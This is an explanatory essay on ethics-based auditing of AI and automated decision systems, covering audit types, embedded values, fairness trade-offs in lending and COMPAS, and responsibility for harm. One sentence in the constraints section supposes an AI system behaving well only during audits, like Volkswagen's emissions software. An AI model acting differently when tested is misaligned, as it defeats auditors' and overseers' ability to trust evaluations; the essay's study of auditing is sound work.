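# Ethics-based auditing of AI systems: finding the values built into them, showing those values, and assigning responsibility for harm

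## What an ethics-based audit is

Ethics-based auditing means checking an automated system, or the organisation behind it, against a stated set of ethical principles. Such systems screen job applicants, approve loans, rank search results or answer questions in conversation. Each favours some interests over others, and the people affected often cannot tell that anyone made a choice.

SABRE, an airline booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960, is a simple early example of the problem. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were using it to book seats on many airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how American's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, even when it was a poor match for the request. The staff then chose sorting criteria, such as connecting points and nonstop service, that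 favoured American's own flights. The list looked neutral to agents, but the airline had put its market share ahead of passengers' time and money. Agents and competitors eventually noticed that the top result was often a longer and more expensive American flight, and the company's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that favouring its own flights was the whole point of building the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

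### The definition and the three tasks

*Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) defines an ethics-based audit as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. A later paper, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021), specifies that the behaviour can be present or past, and that the entity can be a person, a unit of an organisation or a technical system. The principles form the audit's baseline, and the organisation being audited is the auditee. The paper uses the term "ethics-based" because "ethical audit" could just mean an audit carried out ethically.

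They give the audit three tasks. It should identify the values embedded in a system, meaning those its design or behaviour favours, whether or not anyone intended them. It should show those values, chiefly to the developers and managers who can change the system. FairVis, one of the tools they list, draws charts of how a model treats different subgroups of people. The audit should also help to allocate accountability, on the theory that good records let people trace the decisions behind an output and identify who must answer for it.

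An ethics-based audit does not settle which values are right. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants from one group would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 from another. A lender that could identify exactly those people and lent to all of them would treat every creditworthy applicant alike, but its approval rates would be 60% and 40%. To equalise the rates at 50% while making the same number of loans, it could turn away ten people from the first group who would have repaid and lend to ten from the second who would not. Each policy meets a recognised definition of fairness. An auditor can report which policy the lender follows and ask whether the lender has said so publicly and given its reasons. Mökander and colleagues consider that disclosure more important than which definition the lender picks. They also say that an audit does not determine how people should act on its findings, and that it is neither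 good in itself nor enough to guarantee good outcomes.

The result of an audit therefore depends on the baseline, which the auditee may choose. An organisation can adopt a public framework, such as the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, or write its own principles, provided that they are coherent and justifiable. A clean result shows consistency only with the chosen principles. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) objects that audits built on lists of principles come with little guidance on what it means to "identify" a principle in an algorithm, and that in practice such audits are usually open-ended, with no specific benchmark. The objection is fair, because a principle such as "justice" cannot serve as a predefined baseline until somebody specifies what would breach it.

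### What auditors examine

A functionality audit examines the rationale behind a system's decisions, a code audit examines its source code, and an impact audit examines the type, severity and frequency of its outputs' effects on people. All three would have worked on SABRE. Crandall explained the rationale in his testimony, the 1984 rule opened the sorting criteria to inspection, and anyone with a terminal could have counted how often a slower, more expensive American Airlines flight was listed first. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to combine all three kinds of audit.

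Code audits have declined most in usefulness. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues already doubted that reading code would tell investigators much, because no platform's code contains a line instructing it to discriminate by race, and the harm may appear only when an algorithm is run on a particular set of data. The discussion site Reddit published much of its ranking code at the time, and they noted that expert programmers disagreed in public about what the same lines did. Neural networks are even harder to audit this way because they learn their behaviour from data. For these, *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) replaces the code audit with a model audit, which examines how developers designed the model, what data they trained it on and how it performs on standard tests.

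Auditors can also study the organisation through a process audit, in which they interview staff and read documents to judge how a company builds and governs its systems. In a technical audit, they test the system itself, for instance by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs. Mökander (2023) compares the two in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford. Outsiders can run input-output tests without the company's permission, and these tests are good at catching discrimination. Process audits need the company's cooperation, but they can trace a fault to its source, such as unrepresentative training data or weak testing before launch. The distinction matters to readers of an audit report because a company can pass a process audit without anyone having checked what its system does.

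### Law, certificates and codes of conduct

An ethics-based audit concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires. Mökander and Axente (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, call it a "soft" yet "formal" mechanism. It is soft because it is voluntary, and formal because the organisation officially states and documents what it is doing.

Why look beyond the law at all? Sandvig and colleagues offer a case from YouTube. In 2012 some uploaders found that they could earn advertising money by putting suggestive thumbnails on their videos and marking them as "responses" to popular clips, many of them about news and politics. The recommendation algorithm then offered these videos to people who had just watched the news. Nobody broke a law and the algorithm's designers meant no harm, but a system that steers viewers from politics to cleavage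 still deserves a look. (The wider social effect was the authors' extrapolation; no one had measured it.)

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act illustrates the boundary between legal and ethics-based audits. It required providers of high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, which is a legal check. It only encouraged providers of other systems to follow voluntary codes of conduct, and *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* sees room for ethics-based auditing there. Mökander and colleagues also see room for it among providers of high-risk systems, who could use it to show that they adhere to values beyond the legal minimum.

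An audit also differs from certification, in which a third party officially attests in a document that a product or organisation has reached a defined standard. An audit may supply the evidence for a certificate, but an organisation can also audit itself for purely internal purposes without certifying anything. Publishing a code of conduct takes only a web page, whereas the central activity of an audit is demonstrating that practice matches the code. Audits are therefore useful against "ethics bluewashing", meaning unsubstantiated claims that make a company look more ethical than it is.

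### Who owes what to whom

Mökander and colleagues distribute the work among four parties:

- The organisation that designs or deploys the system is accountable to outsiders for how it behaves.
- Its management must see that the organisation meets its goals, including its ethical commitments, and bears the main responsibility for finding and fixing ethical problems.
- The independent auditor verifies what the organisation claims about its processes and systems, and makes sure that enough documentation exists to answer an inquiry from a public authority or from a person about whom the system has made a decision.
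- Regulators monitor organisations on behalf of the government and of the people subject to the decisions.

Each party depends on the others. The auditor needs access from the organisation, including the freedom to test the system in both typical and unusual scenarios. Both need regulators to provide common reporting formats and evaluation criteria. Without these, nobody can compare one audit with another. One proposal is that when a system fails, both its auditor and its owner should lose their licences, which would discourage auditors from going easy on their clients.

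Auditor independence is the weak point in this arrangement. The auditor may be a government body, a contractor, an industry association or a special unit inside the company, so long as it works outside the regular chain of command. This is a lenient definition, and the authors concede that internal audits and those by paid professional firms both raise doubts about objectivity. Two years later, writing about language models, Mökander and colleagues insisted on external auditors, because competition and fast-growing capabilities tempt companies to ignore inconvenient internal findings. They also wanted those auditors to collaborate closely with the companies, and admitted that this could reasonably raise questions about the auditors' independence.

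### From software checks to language models

Ethics-based auditing has two roots in the 1970s. Computer scientists were working out how to check that software met predefined standards of functionality and reliability. Meanwhile, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study, a field experiment for detecting racial discrimination in housing. In a common version for the job market, researchers send employers equivalent applications under names that signal different races and compare the replies.

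Sandvig and colleagues applied that method to internet platforms in 2014. They compared five designs, from reading disclosed code to creating false user accounts, and preferred one in which a crowd of recruited users runs set queries and passes on the results. Software posing as users would probably have violated US computer-misuse law. These audits were adversarial, meant to expose a platform that might well resist.

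In the 2021 papers, the audit became something an organisation undergoes voluntarily. By then, more than 75 organisations had published ethical guidelines for AI, but few had a way to turn their principles into checks. Firms such as PwC and Deloitte were developing audit frameworks for clients. The longer paper on the definition draws on a review of 122 articles and reports and a survey of existing tools, so its claims about what audits achieve are arguments, and it describes the benefits as potential. Mökander's 2023 thesis found that most research still treated ethics-based auditing as a theoretical proposition. The thesis set out to help fill the gap with a case study of the drug company AstraZeneca. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* reports that the company had an outside party audit its practices against its own principles in 2021.

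Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made this scheme hard to apply. A functionality audit requires a known purpose, and an impact audit requires observable effects. A general-purpose model has neither when its developer finishes training it, because other companies will later adapt it to uses the developer cannot foresee. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues responded by proposing three layers of auditing.

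*Governance audits* examine the company that builds the model. Auditors review its management systems, create an audit trail (a record of the model's purpose, design choices, training data and tests) and map who is responsible for what. They need more access than in any other type of audit, to staff and documents as well as data.

*Model audits* examine the model after its initial training and before release. The paper suggests testing at least performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, resistance to leaking training data, and truthfulness. For truthfulness, it cites TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 domains that yields a percentage score.

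*Application audits* examine each product built on the model, first its intended function and then, continuously, its effects on users.

The three layers of auditing inform one another. Model auditors list the model's limitations, and application auditors check that a product stays within them. Logs from products in use go back to the developer for the next redesign, and governance auditors check that the developer has a procedure for using this feedback. Under this proposal, governance and model audits would be obligatory, while application audits would be applied more selectively.

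This scheme is broader than an ethics-based audit because it also covers legality and technical soundness, but none of its four suggested model tests measures what the model favours when values conflict, which was the first task in the 2021 definition. The paper offers the four tests only as examples, and it argues that questions such as unjust discrimination depend too much on context to settle at the level of the model. It also acknowledges a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A high TruthfulQA score, for instance, does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field.

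### Criteria and constraints

Mökander and colleagues set seven criteria for any ethics-based audit. The audit should treat the system as part of its social setting (holistic), record decisions and who made them (traceable), link misconduct to proportionate sanctions (accountable) and fit the organisation's policies and incentives (strategic). It should also proceed by questions and answers between auditor and auditee (dialectic), continue after launch (continuous) and feed its findings into the next version (driving redesign). They doubt that any real audit will meet all seven at once.

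They are at least as frank about the obstacles. Mökander and Floridi had already listed sixteen, in four groups.

| Group | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Conceptual | People disagree about high-level principles; values conflict and force trade-offs; the side effects of complex systems are hard to quantify; simplified explanations lose information |
| Technical | Systems can be opaque; audits can put private data at risk; step-by-step compliance checks fit badly with agile software development; tests may not predict behaviour in real use |
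| Economic and social | Costs may fall unfairly on some sectors or groups; ethical demands compete with incentives to innovate; auditees can game the audit; AI's transformative effects make it hard to know what should trigger an audit; audits may reinforce existing power structures |
| Organisational and institutional | It is unclear who audits whom; auditors may lack access or information; AI systems cross borders and jurisdictions do not |

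The longer paper keeps the list almost unchanged, though it recasts the item about transformative effects as a challenge to human dignity.

The authors expect research to ease the technical obstacles, but they think the conceptual ones are permanent because no invention or political decision will end disagreement about what fairness requires. The economic obstacles depend on incentives, and there is a discouraging precedent. Volkswagen installed software that manipulated its diesel cars' exhaust during emissions tests, and an AI system could likewise behave well only during audits.

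Access may be the most immediate limit on an audit. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and the authors consider an audit infeasible without either the companies' cooperation or strong legal compulsion. Even a willing company may not have the data an auditor needs. If nobody has recorded which applicants belong to a protected group, an auditor cannot determine whether the system disadvantages that group.

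## What it means for a value to be built into a system

Even with full access, an auditor can find values in a system only if systems can have values. Bridges and loan models don't have opinions, but people who call them value-laden may mean that their makers had values, that their effects were good or bad, or that something in them favours one outcome over another. The auditor would look to the makers' records for the first meaning, to the people affected for the second, and to the system itself for the third. The evidence on whether systems can have values is conceptual, consisting of definitions and of examples that test whether those definitions give sensible answers.

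### Intended, embodied and realised values

In 2014, the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes defended a strict definition: an artefact embodies a value only if its designers designed it for that value and the artefact, when properly used, promotes the value because of that design. One of their main examples was the sea dike. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), quotes their reason for choosing it, which is that a dike's function, protection from flooding, is hard to tell apart from the value of safety. A bread knife can kill people, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it to kill. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, however good its designers' intentions.

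When extended to AI systems, the account distinguishes three kinds of value. *Intended values* are the ones the designers aimed for. *Embodied values* are the intended values that the design delivers when the system is used properly. *Realised values* are the ones the system brings about in actual use, whether proper or not.

A system's intended, embodied and realised values can differ. The pacemaker has an intended value that it does not embody. A self-driving car may embody safety and still kill several people in freak conditions, since one such crash does not show that the design was unsafe. An auditor therefore needs different evidence for each kind of value. Evidence of intended values is found in design documents and people's memories, which a process audit examines. An impact audit detects realised values. To establish an embodied value, the auditor needs both kinds of evidence, plus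 an argument that the effects come from the design and would not disappear with better users or better luck.

SABRE was an easy case because American Airlines staff intended the bias and the ranking produced it. YouTube was a harder case because its algorithm recommended suggestive videos to news viewers, though its designers had meant no harm. On the strict account, a system that regularly causes harm it was not designed to cause fails to embody a good value rather than embodying a bad one, but its designers acquire a duty to redesign it once the pattern is clear.

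Ethics-based auditing uses a wider definition of an embedded value, which does not require intention. An auditor can therefore say directly that a hiring tool that keeps rejecting women has a value built into it, even if nobody intended that. Researchers studying the chatbot Claude adopted a working definition based on the values its answers appear to reflect. An auditor who finds an embedded value under the wider definition does not yet know whether anyone wanted it there.

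*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) distinguishes explicit from implicit ways of building values into a system. Programmers can write a value as a rule, but they must then spell out the exceptions and decide in advance which value wins a conflict. They can also write a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the system can weigh outcomes against each other. A lender might decide that one default is as bad as five lost customers. Either way, an auditor has something to read. A system that learns from past decisions picks up whatever patterns they contain, even if nobody ever stated them, and developers' working habits may embed values in the same unstated way. To find learned values, the auditor has to test the system's behaviour, and test it again later, because a system that keeps learning can drift away from a value its designers built in.

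### Are artefacts neutral?

Some people think the search for values in artefacts is misguided, because only people have values and artefacts are just tools. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has given the fullest argument for this view. In Miller's reconstruction, if the claim that artefacts contain values is to be more than a figure of speech, somebody must be able to find those values in them. Nobody can, so either artefacts contain no values or they contain them only in some trivial sense.

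Pitt's main target is a story about the New York planner Robert Moses, who supposedly ordered overpasses on the Long Island parkways built too low for buses, so that Black residents who relied on public transport could not reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but it works as a thought experiment. Pitt imagines looking at the drawings for the bridges and asks where the racism is. The drawings give numbers for the clearance and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing marks the clearance as a human value and the depth as plain engineering. Pitt also asks about the values in the finished bridges, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

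Miller argues that people identify values by asking for reasons. High bars between the seats of a city bench look unremarkable until someone asks why they are there and learns that they stop homeless people from lying down. Under Miller's principle, an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and has those features for no other good reason. The principle applies fairly well to software. A lender may have an innocent reason for using postcodes in its model, and an auditor can ask for that reason and check it.

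A separate objection is that the claim is trivial. Pitt argues that all human decisions involve values, so it adds nothing to say that decisions about technology do. Miller replies that artefacts outlast the decisions behind them. If the story about Moses is true, the bridges kept stopping buses long after open segregation was no longer respectable. Similarly, organisations often keep running old software after everyone who understood it has left.

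Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees with Miller's conclusion but not with the reasoning behind it. Miller argues, for instance, that built-in values need not be identifiable, because they often work best when nobody notices them. Heyndels replies that something hard to identify can still be identifiable. A programmer might be able to tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, even though someone who cannot program could not.

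Heyndels argues that Pitt's real mistake is to treat artefacts as mere physical objects. A hammer can malfunction, and nobody could tell this from its weight and dimensions without knowing what hammers are for. Artefacts therefore have functions, which ordinary research can study. Historians check sources to argue about Moses's intentions, and sociologists discover functions that an object's owners never thought about. Some functions are harmful and unintended, as with an HP camera that became notorious in 2009 for tracking a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels is willing to say that such technologies go against the value of fairness, which brings this theory close to the auditors' wider definition.

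This is the better reply, but one step in it can still be challenged. Research can show that a camera loses track of dark faces, but calling that unfair requires a moral standard, which in an audit comes from the baseline and not from any measurement. A follower of Pitt could therefore accept every number in an audit report and object only that the values belong to the company, not to its software. The auditor would run the same tests either way. Both sides are mainly worried about people making excuses. Pitt fears that talk of values in machines lets people blame the machine, while Miller notes that arms dealers already disclaim responsibility for their weapons by saying that technology is neutral.

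### A lender, two groups and an equation

The lender in the earlier example could predict exactly who would repay. Real lenders make mistakes, and a model that seems fair can distribute them very unevenly.

Suppose that a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. Its model flags likely defaulters, and the lender turns them down.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
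| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged | 375 | 150 |
| Flagged correctly | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged wrongly | 75 | 30 |
| Precision (correct flags out of all flags) | 80% | 80% |
| Hit rate (correct flags out of all defaulters) | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags out of all reliable borrowers) | 15% | 3.75% |

The model treats the two groups alike by two sensible measures. Its flags are right 80% of the time in each group, and it flags 60% of the defaulters in each. But a reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be wrongly refused as one in the second.

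Nobody need have chosen that ratio. It follows from an identity in work by Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- FPR is the false positive rate.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group that would default, so p/(1 − p) is the number of defaulters per reliable borrower.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, another name for precision, so (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of wrong flags per correct flag.
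- TPR is the true positive rate, or hit rate. Chouldechova writes it as 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate, the share of defaulters that the model misses.

Multiplying the number of defaulters per reliable borrower by the share of defaulters that the model catches gives correct flags per reliable borrower. Multiplying that by wrong flags per correct flag gives wrong flags per reliable borrower, which is the false positive rate. For the first group, the rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The second group has one defaulter for every four reliable borrowers, so its rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.0375. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the entire gap comes from the base rates. Better engineering could reduce the errors, but as long as any wrong flags remain, equal precision and equal hit rates guarantee that these groups will have unequal false positive rates.

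Chouldechova was trying to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to receive a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company that developed the score, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both races. Both claims were correct, because the two groups reoffended at different rates. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given that difference, a score whose high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups had to make at least one type of error more often for one group than for the other.

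That explains why there was a gap, but only part of its size. With equal precision and equal hit rates, those base rates would produce a ratio of about 1.6. Much of the rest comes from the score's higher hit rate among Black defendants. Chouldechova also found that, after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge, the odds of a high-risk rating were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants who did not reoffend as for white defendants who did not.

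*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a companion result for scores that express a probability. The first of its three conditions is calibration, which means that among people in each group with a score of 30%, about 30% should default. The other two are that the average score among defaulters is the same in both groups, and that the average score among people who repay is also the same. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups default at the same rate. A score that approximately meets them must come close to one of those two cases. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a loan officer as much as to a neural network.

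### Which rate to equalise

Precision, hit rates and false positive rates cannot all be equal across groups here, and Chouldechova sets out the options. One is the lender's present policy, which keeps precision and hit rates equal but leaves false positive rates unequal.

Alternatively, the lender could keep precision at 80% and equalise the false positive rates. To lower the first group's rate to 3.75%, it would have to cut the hit rate there to 15%, catching 75 defaulters instead of 300. It could not raise the second group's rate to 15% at that precision, because even if the model caught every defaulter in that group, the rate would reach only 6.25%. Chouldechova found that COMPAS would similarly have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

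The remaining option is to equalise both error rates and let precision differ, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in some cases. One way is to set a different cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. With a common cut-off at 50% risk, their false positive rates were 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 30% raised its false positive rate to 26.9% and reduced its false negative rate from 52.6% to 26.6%, close to the first group's 28.2%.

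This helped nobody in the first group. If these were loans, the lender would now refuse a person in the second group with a 40% risk of default but lend to a person in the first group with the same risk. By the identity, precision in the second group would drop from 68.5% to about 54%.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes a strong case that the false positive rate is a poor guide to how a group is faring, because it depends on the mix of risks within the group. The paper concerns bail decisions, but the same point applies to the lender. Suppose that 500 more people from the first group apply, all so safe that the model flags none of them. The lender still wrongly refuses the same 75 reliable borrowers, but the rate halves, from 15% to 7.5%. An auditor who tracked only that rate would report an improvement. In some circumstances, worse predictions can also lower a group's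 false positive rate.

The false positive rate still captures undeserved penalties, which the other measures leave out. Chouldechova considers a sentencing policy with one penalty for high-risk defendants and a lighter one for everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the lender charged flagged applicants $400 extra instead of refusing them, reliable borrowers in the first group would pay $45 more on average than reliable borrowers in the second. They have done nothing to deserve the extra charge, which is essentially why Kleinberg and colleagues count balance between the groups as a condition of fairness. They do not recommend which condition should take priority, however, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than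 a statistical one.

Without taking sides, an auditor can calculate every rate, see which ones the lender has equalised and work out the consequences of the alternatives. This shows that, in this model, the reliability of flags takes priority over an equal risk of wrongful refusal for reliable borrowers, a value the lender may never have discussed. But two people can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether fewer wrongful refusals justify 225 more undetected defaulters.

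The inputs to that arithmetic may be inaccurate too. Chouldechova warns that many offenders are never caught. In the FBI statistics of the time, police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the chance of getting caught differs between groups, so does the error in the base rates. Lenders also have incomplete data, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

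### Who chooses the baseline

This makes it seem risky to let organisations choose their own baseline. The lender could pass an audit by adopting the principle that a flag should mean the same thing in every group, or that the model should detect defaulters equally well in every group. With the same model, it would fail if it adopted the principle that reliable borrowers should face the same risk of refusal whatever their group.

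Mökander and colleagues use the term "ethics shopping" for mixing and matching principles from different sources to justify what an organisation is already doing. A company that writes its principles after running its tests would almost certainly pass an audit against them. Mökander and colleagues still accept self-chosen baselines because they consider it naive to think that anyone must settle the disputes of moral and political philosophy before designing a system. They answer the objection with the conditions described earlier, that the principles be coherent and that the organisation make its choice public and give reasons for it.

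Requiring coherence rules out very little, because each of the lender's possible principles is coherent and has respectable defenders. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that, outside their special cases, any risk score can naturally be criticized as biased. A lender with a reasonably good model can probably also find some natural standard of fairness that the model meets.

Publicity achieves more, but how much depends on what the lender publishes. A rejected applicant learns almost nothing if the lender announces only that its model meets a recognised standard of fairness. If the lender publishes the base rate, precision and hit rate for each group, anyone can use the identity to calculate the false positive rates, even if the lender would rather not discuss them. The reply to the objection mostly fails in the first case and succeeds fairly well in the second. It would be stronger still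 if the lender had to commit to its principle before seeing the test results.

The requirement to give reasons is harder to enforce, because someone has to judge whether the reasons are good. In a voluntary audit, the people harmed by the choice have no power to reject the justification. A reliable borrower in the first group may understand the lender's explanation and still think it wrong.

An alternative is a common list of values, which would at least prevent a company from quietly leaving out justice. In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) build on their own comparison of AI guidelines, international conventions and regulations, in which they found near consensus on ethical values and principles. They define a value as a desirable state and a principle as a guide to action, and they identify three values: understanding, justice and well-being.

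It would not settle which rate the lender should equalise, since each option has some claim to be just. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that such concepts are too abstract for developers to implement directly, and they expect any general scheme to need adapting to each system. Someone still has to turn "justice" into a numerical test that a model can pass or fail, and if that person works for the lender, they can again choose the test that suits the lender.

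The 1984 disclosure rule for airline reservation systems suggests a way to narrow that opportunity, because a general assurance of fairness would not have satisfied it. A comparable rule would require lenders to publish, for every group, all of these rates, including those they had chosen not to equalise.

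## How an audit is supposed to assign responsibility for harm

If the lender published all its error rates, a reliable borrower it had refused could see how often the model refuses reliable borrowers. The borrower still would not know who decided to accept that error rate, or whom to ask about it. Mökander and colleagues argue that good records can provide this information, and they expect an audit to use such records to allocate accountability.

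Applied to the lender, the argument has five steps:

1. The lender makes its decisions by regular procedures and records them.
2. From the records, an auditor works out which choices led to a particular refusal.
3. The records also name the person or committee behind each choice.
4. Someone with the standing to ask requires that person or committee to justify the choice.
5. If the justification is not good enough, a proportionate sanction follows.

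To trace the refusal to particular choices, an auditor has to work out whether different choices would have changed the outcome. Suppose the applicant's predicted risk was 31% and the lender refuses anyone above 30%. The auditor can then see from the log that a slightly higher cut-off would have got this person the loan. It is harder to learn whether different training data would have changed the score, because somebody has to retrain the model and score the applicant again, which is possible only if the lender kept the old data and settings. The lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an auditor may be able to explain the refusal from the records but cannot tell from them whether it was a mistake.

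"Who is responsible?" can mean "who caused this?", "who is to blame?" or "who has to deal with it?", so the argument can easily seem to prove more than it does. Records mostly help answer the first question. Whether the committee that chose 30% did anything wrong is a moral question. Every lender has to refuse somebody, and causing a refusal is not the same as being at fault for it. Only an institution with the necessary power can make the committee answer for its choice and penalise it for a bad answer.

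### Accountability, blame and liability

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can impose consequences. This is close to the definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, who calls the party that must answer the "actor" and the party that asks questions and passes judgement the "forum". Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, read Bovens as leaving each scheme to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. For the lender, the forum might be a regulator, a journalist or a group that represents borrowers.

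On the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, which Cooper and colleagues use, people are to blame for a harm only if they caused it by acting faultily. People who are to blame should nearly always have to answer for the harm, but others may have to answer for it too. For example, an executive may have to do so simply because they hold a senior position or can explain the system.

Liability is a legal matter, mainly of who must compensate the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse liability with responsibility in general, and so overlook the duty to answer for the harm.

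Suppose a careless analyst deletes a column of data and the lender refuses two hundred creditworthy applicants as a result. The analyst is to blame, the head of credit has to explain to the regulator why nobody noticed, and the lender pays whatever compensation the law requires. An auditor who reported only the analyst's name would leave out most of what the regulator needs to know.

### A responsibility map for the lender

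A lender can settle who answers for what before anything goes wrong. In their paper on intervention points, Mökander and colleagues list eleven places in an organisation where an audit can prompt and document ethical deliberation, from value statements and staff training to the monitoring of outputs. A smaller map, covering only the scoring model, might look like this (the job titles are invented):

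| Decision | What somebody must be able to explain | Lender built the model | Lender bought the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Why the model predicts a missed payment within one year and not, say, an unpaid debt after three | Head of credit risk | No name: the vendor chose one target for all its customers |
| Training data | Why the developers used these past loans, and how they allowed for applicants whose loans the lender never made | Head of data science | No name: the vendor treats its data as a trade secret |
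| Threshold | Why the lender refuses people above this level of risk | Credit committee | Credit committee, or no name if the lender simply kept the vendor's default |
| Human override | When a loan officer may reverse the model's recommendation, and on what information | Head of lending for the rule, loan officer for each decision | The same |
| Monitoring | Who compares results with forecasts, and who can switch the model off | Head of model risk | Split: the lender sees who defaults, but only the vendor can retrain the model |

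The vendor's staff chose the target and the data, but the lender's auditor has no right to see their records. The vendor may also have started from a model that a third company trained. Cooper and colleagues point out that developers design such models for many purposes while each customer uses them for one, and that this mismatch can lead to harm. They think the developer may share the blame if it never properly specified the intended use.

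The lender itself can fill part of the gap in the map, because somebody there signed the contract. Mökander and colleagues conclude from data-protection practice that organisations should carry out an independent ethical evaluation of software they buy. The map therefore needs a sixth row, for procurement. The person named there may not be able to explain the training data, but can explain why the lender bought the model without that explanation. To fill the remaining cells, the lender would have to insist on a contract that gives its auditor access to the vendor's records.

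### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote about "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. An essay on the website AIhub explains that responsibility in complex organisations tends to spread across so many people that no individual seems accountable for the result. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. Often no one at a company is responsible for every development decision. Separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and sometimes the fault is in the hardware.

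Machine learning involves more people in building a system. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, one group defines the task and picks the data, and another chooses the type of model. Developers then train many versions, keep the one that scores best on some metric, and start again if none is good enough. A bias in the data can grow as it passes through these stages. It can also be unclear who is owed an answer. For example, if a lender's model makes more errors about one group, the lender might owe an answer to everyone in that group, since all of them ran a higher risk, or only to the people it wrongly refused. The second option is hardly workable, because the lender cannot tell who those people are.

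Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing harm through borrowed components as a solvable technical challenge. A decent audit trail should help to find a bad choice if somebody made one. But suppose that the head of credit risk chose a one-year target because those data were plentiful, the data scientists dropped old loans because incomes had changed, and the committee adopted the usual cut-off. Each choice is defensible, but together they might still produce a model that wrongly refuses reliable borrowers far more often in one group than in the other. A complete audit trail would then list several people who had all done their jobs properly.

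### Harm without fault

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines create cases in which nobody can justly be blamed. On this view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual shows who had control. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

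A machine that keeps learning after delivery does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The lift had adjusted its own settings to the building's traffic, and its manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. Better programming could not have removed all such errors, because such a machine learns by trial and error. Matthias thinks society must either give up these machines, which is unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

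If the lender trains its model once, freezes it and tests it before launch, it is in a better position than the lift manufacturer, because it can estimate how often the model will be wrong even though it cannot predict each refusal. Matthias dismisses this kind of answer in a footnote, because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that guarantees nothing about a particular lift. This is correct about blame for a single error, but somebody at the lender decided that the expected error rate was acceptable, and a regulator can ask that person to defend the decision. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, which allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Matthias also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, since a lender can owe an explanation or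 compensation even when nobody deserves blame.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias's own example of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle gives some support to the second claim. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, while radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible and society absorbs the cost. Societies already use taxes and insurance to spread such losses.

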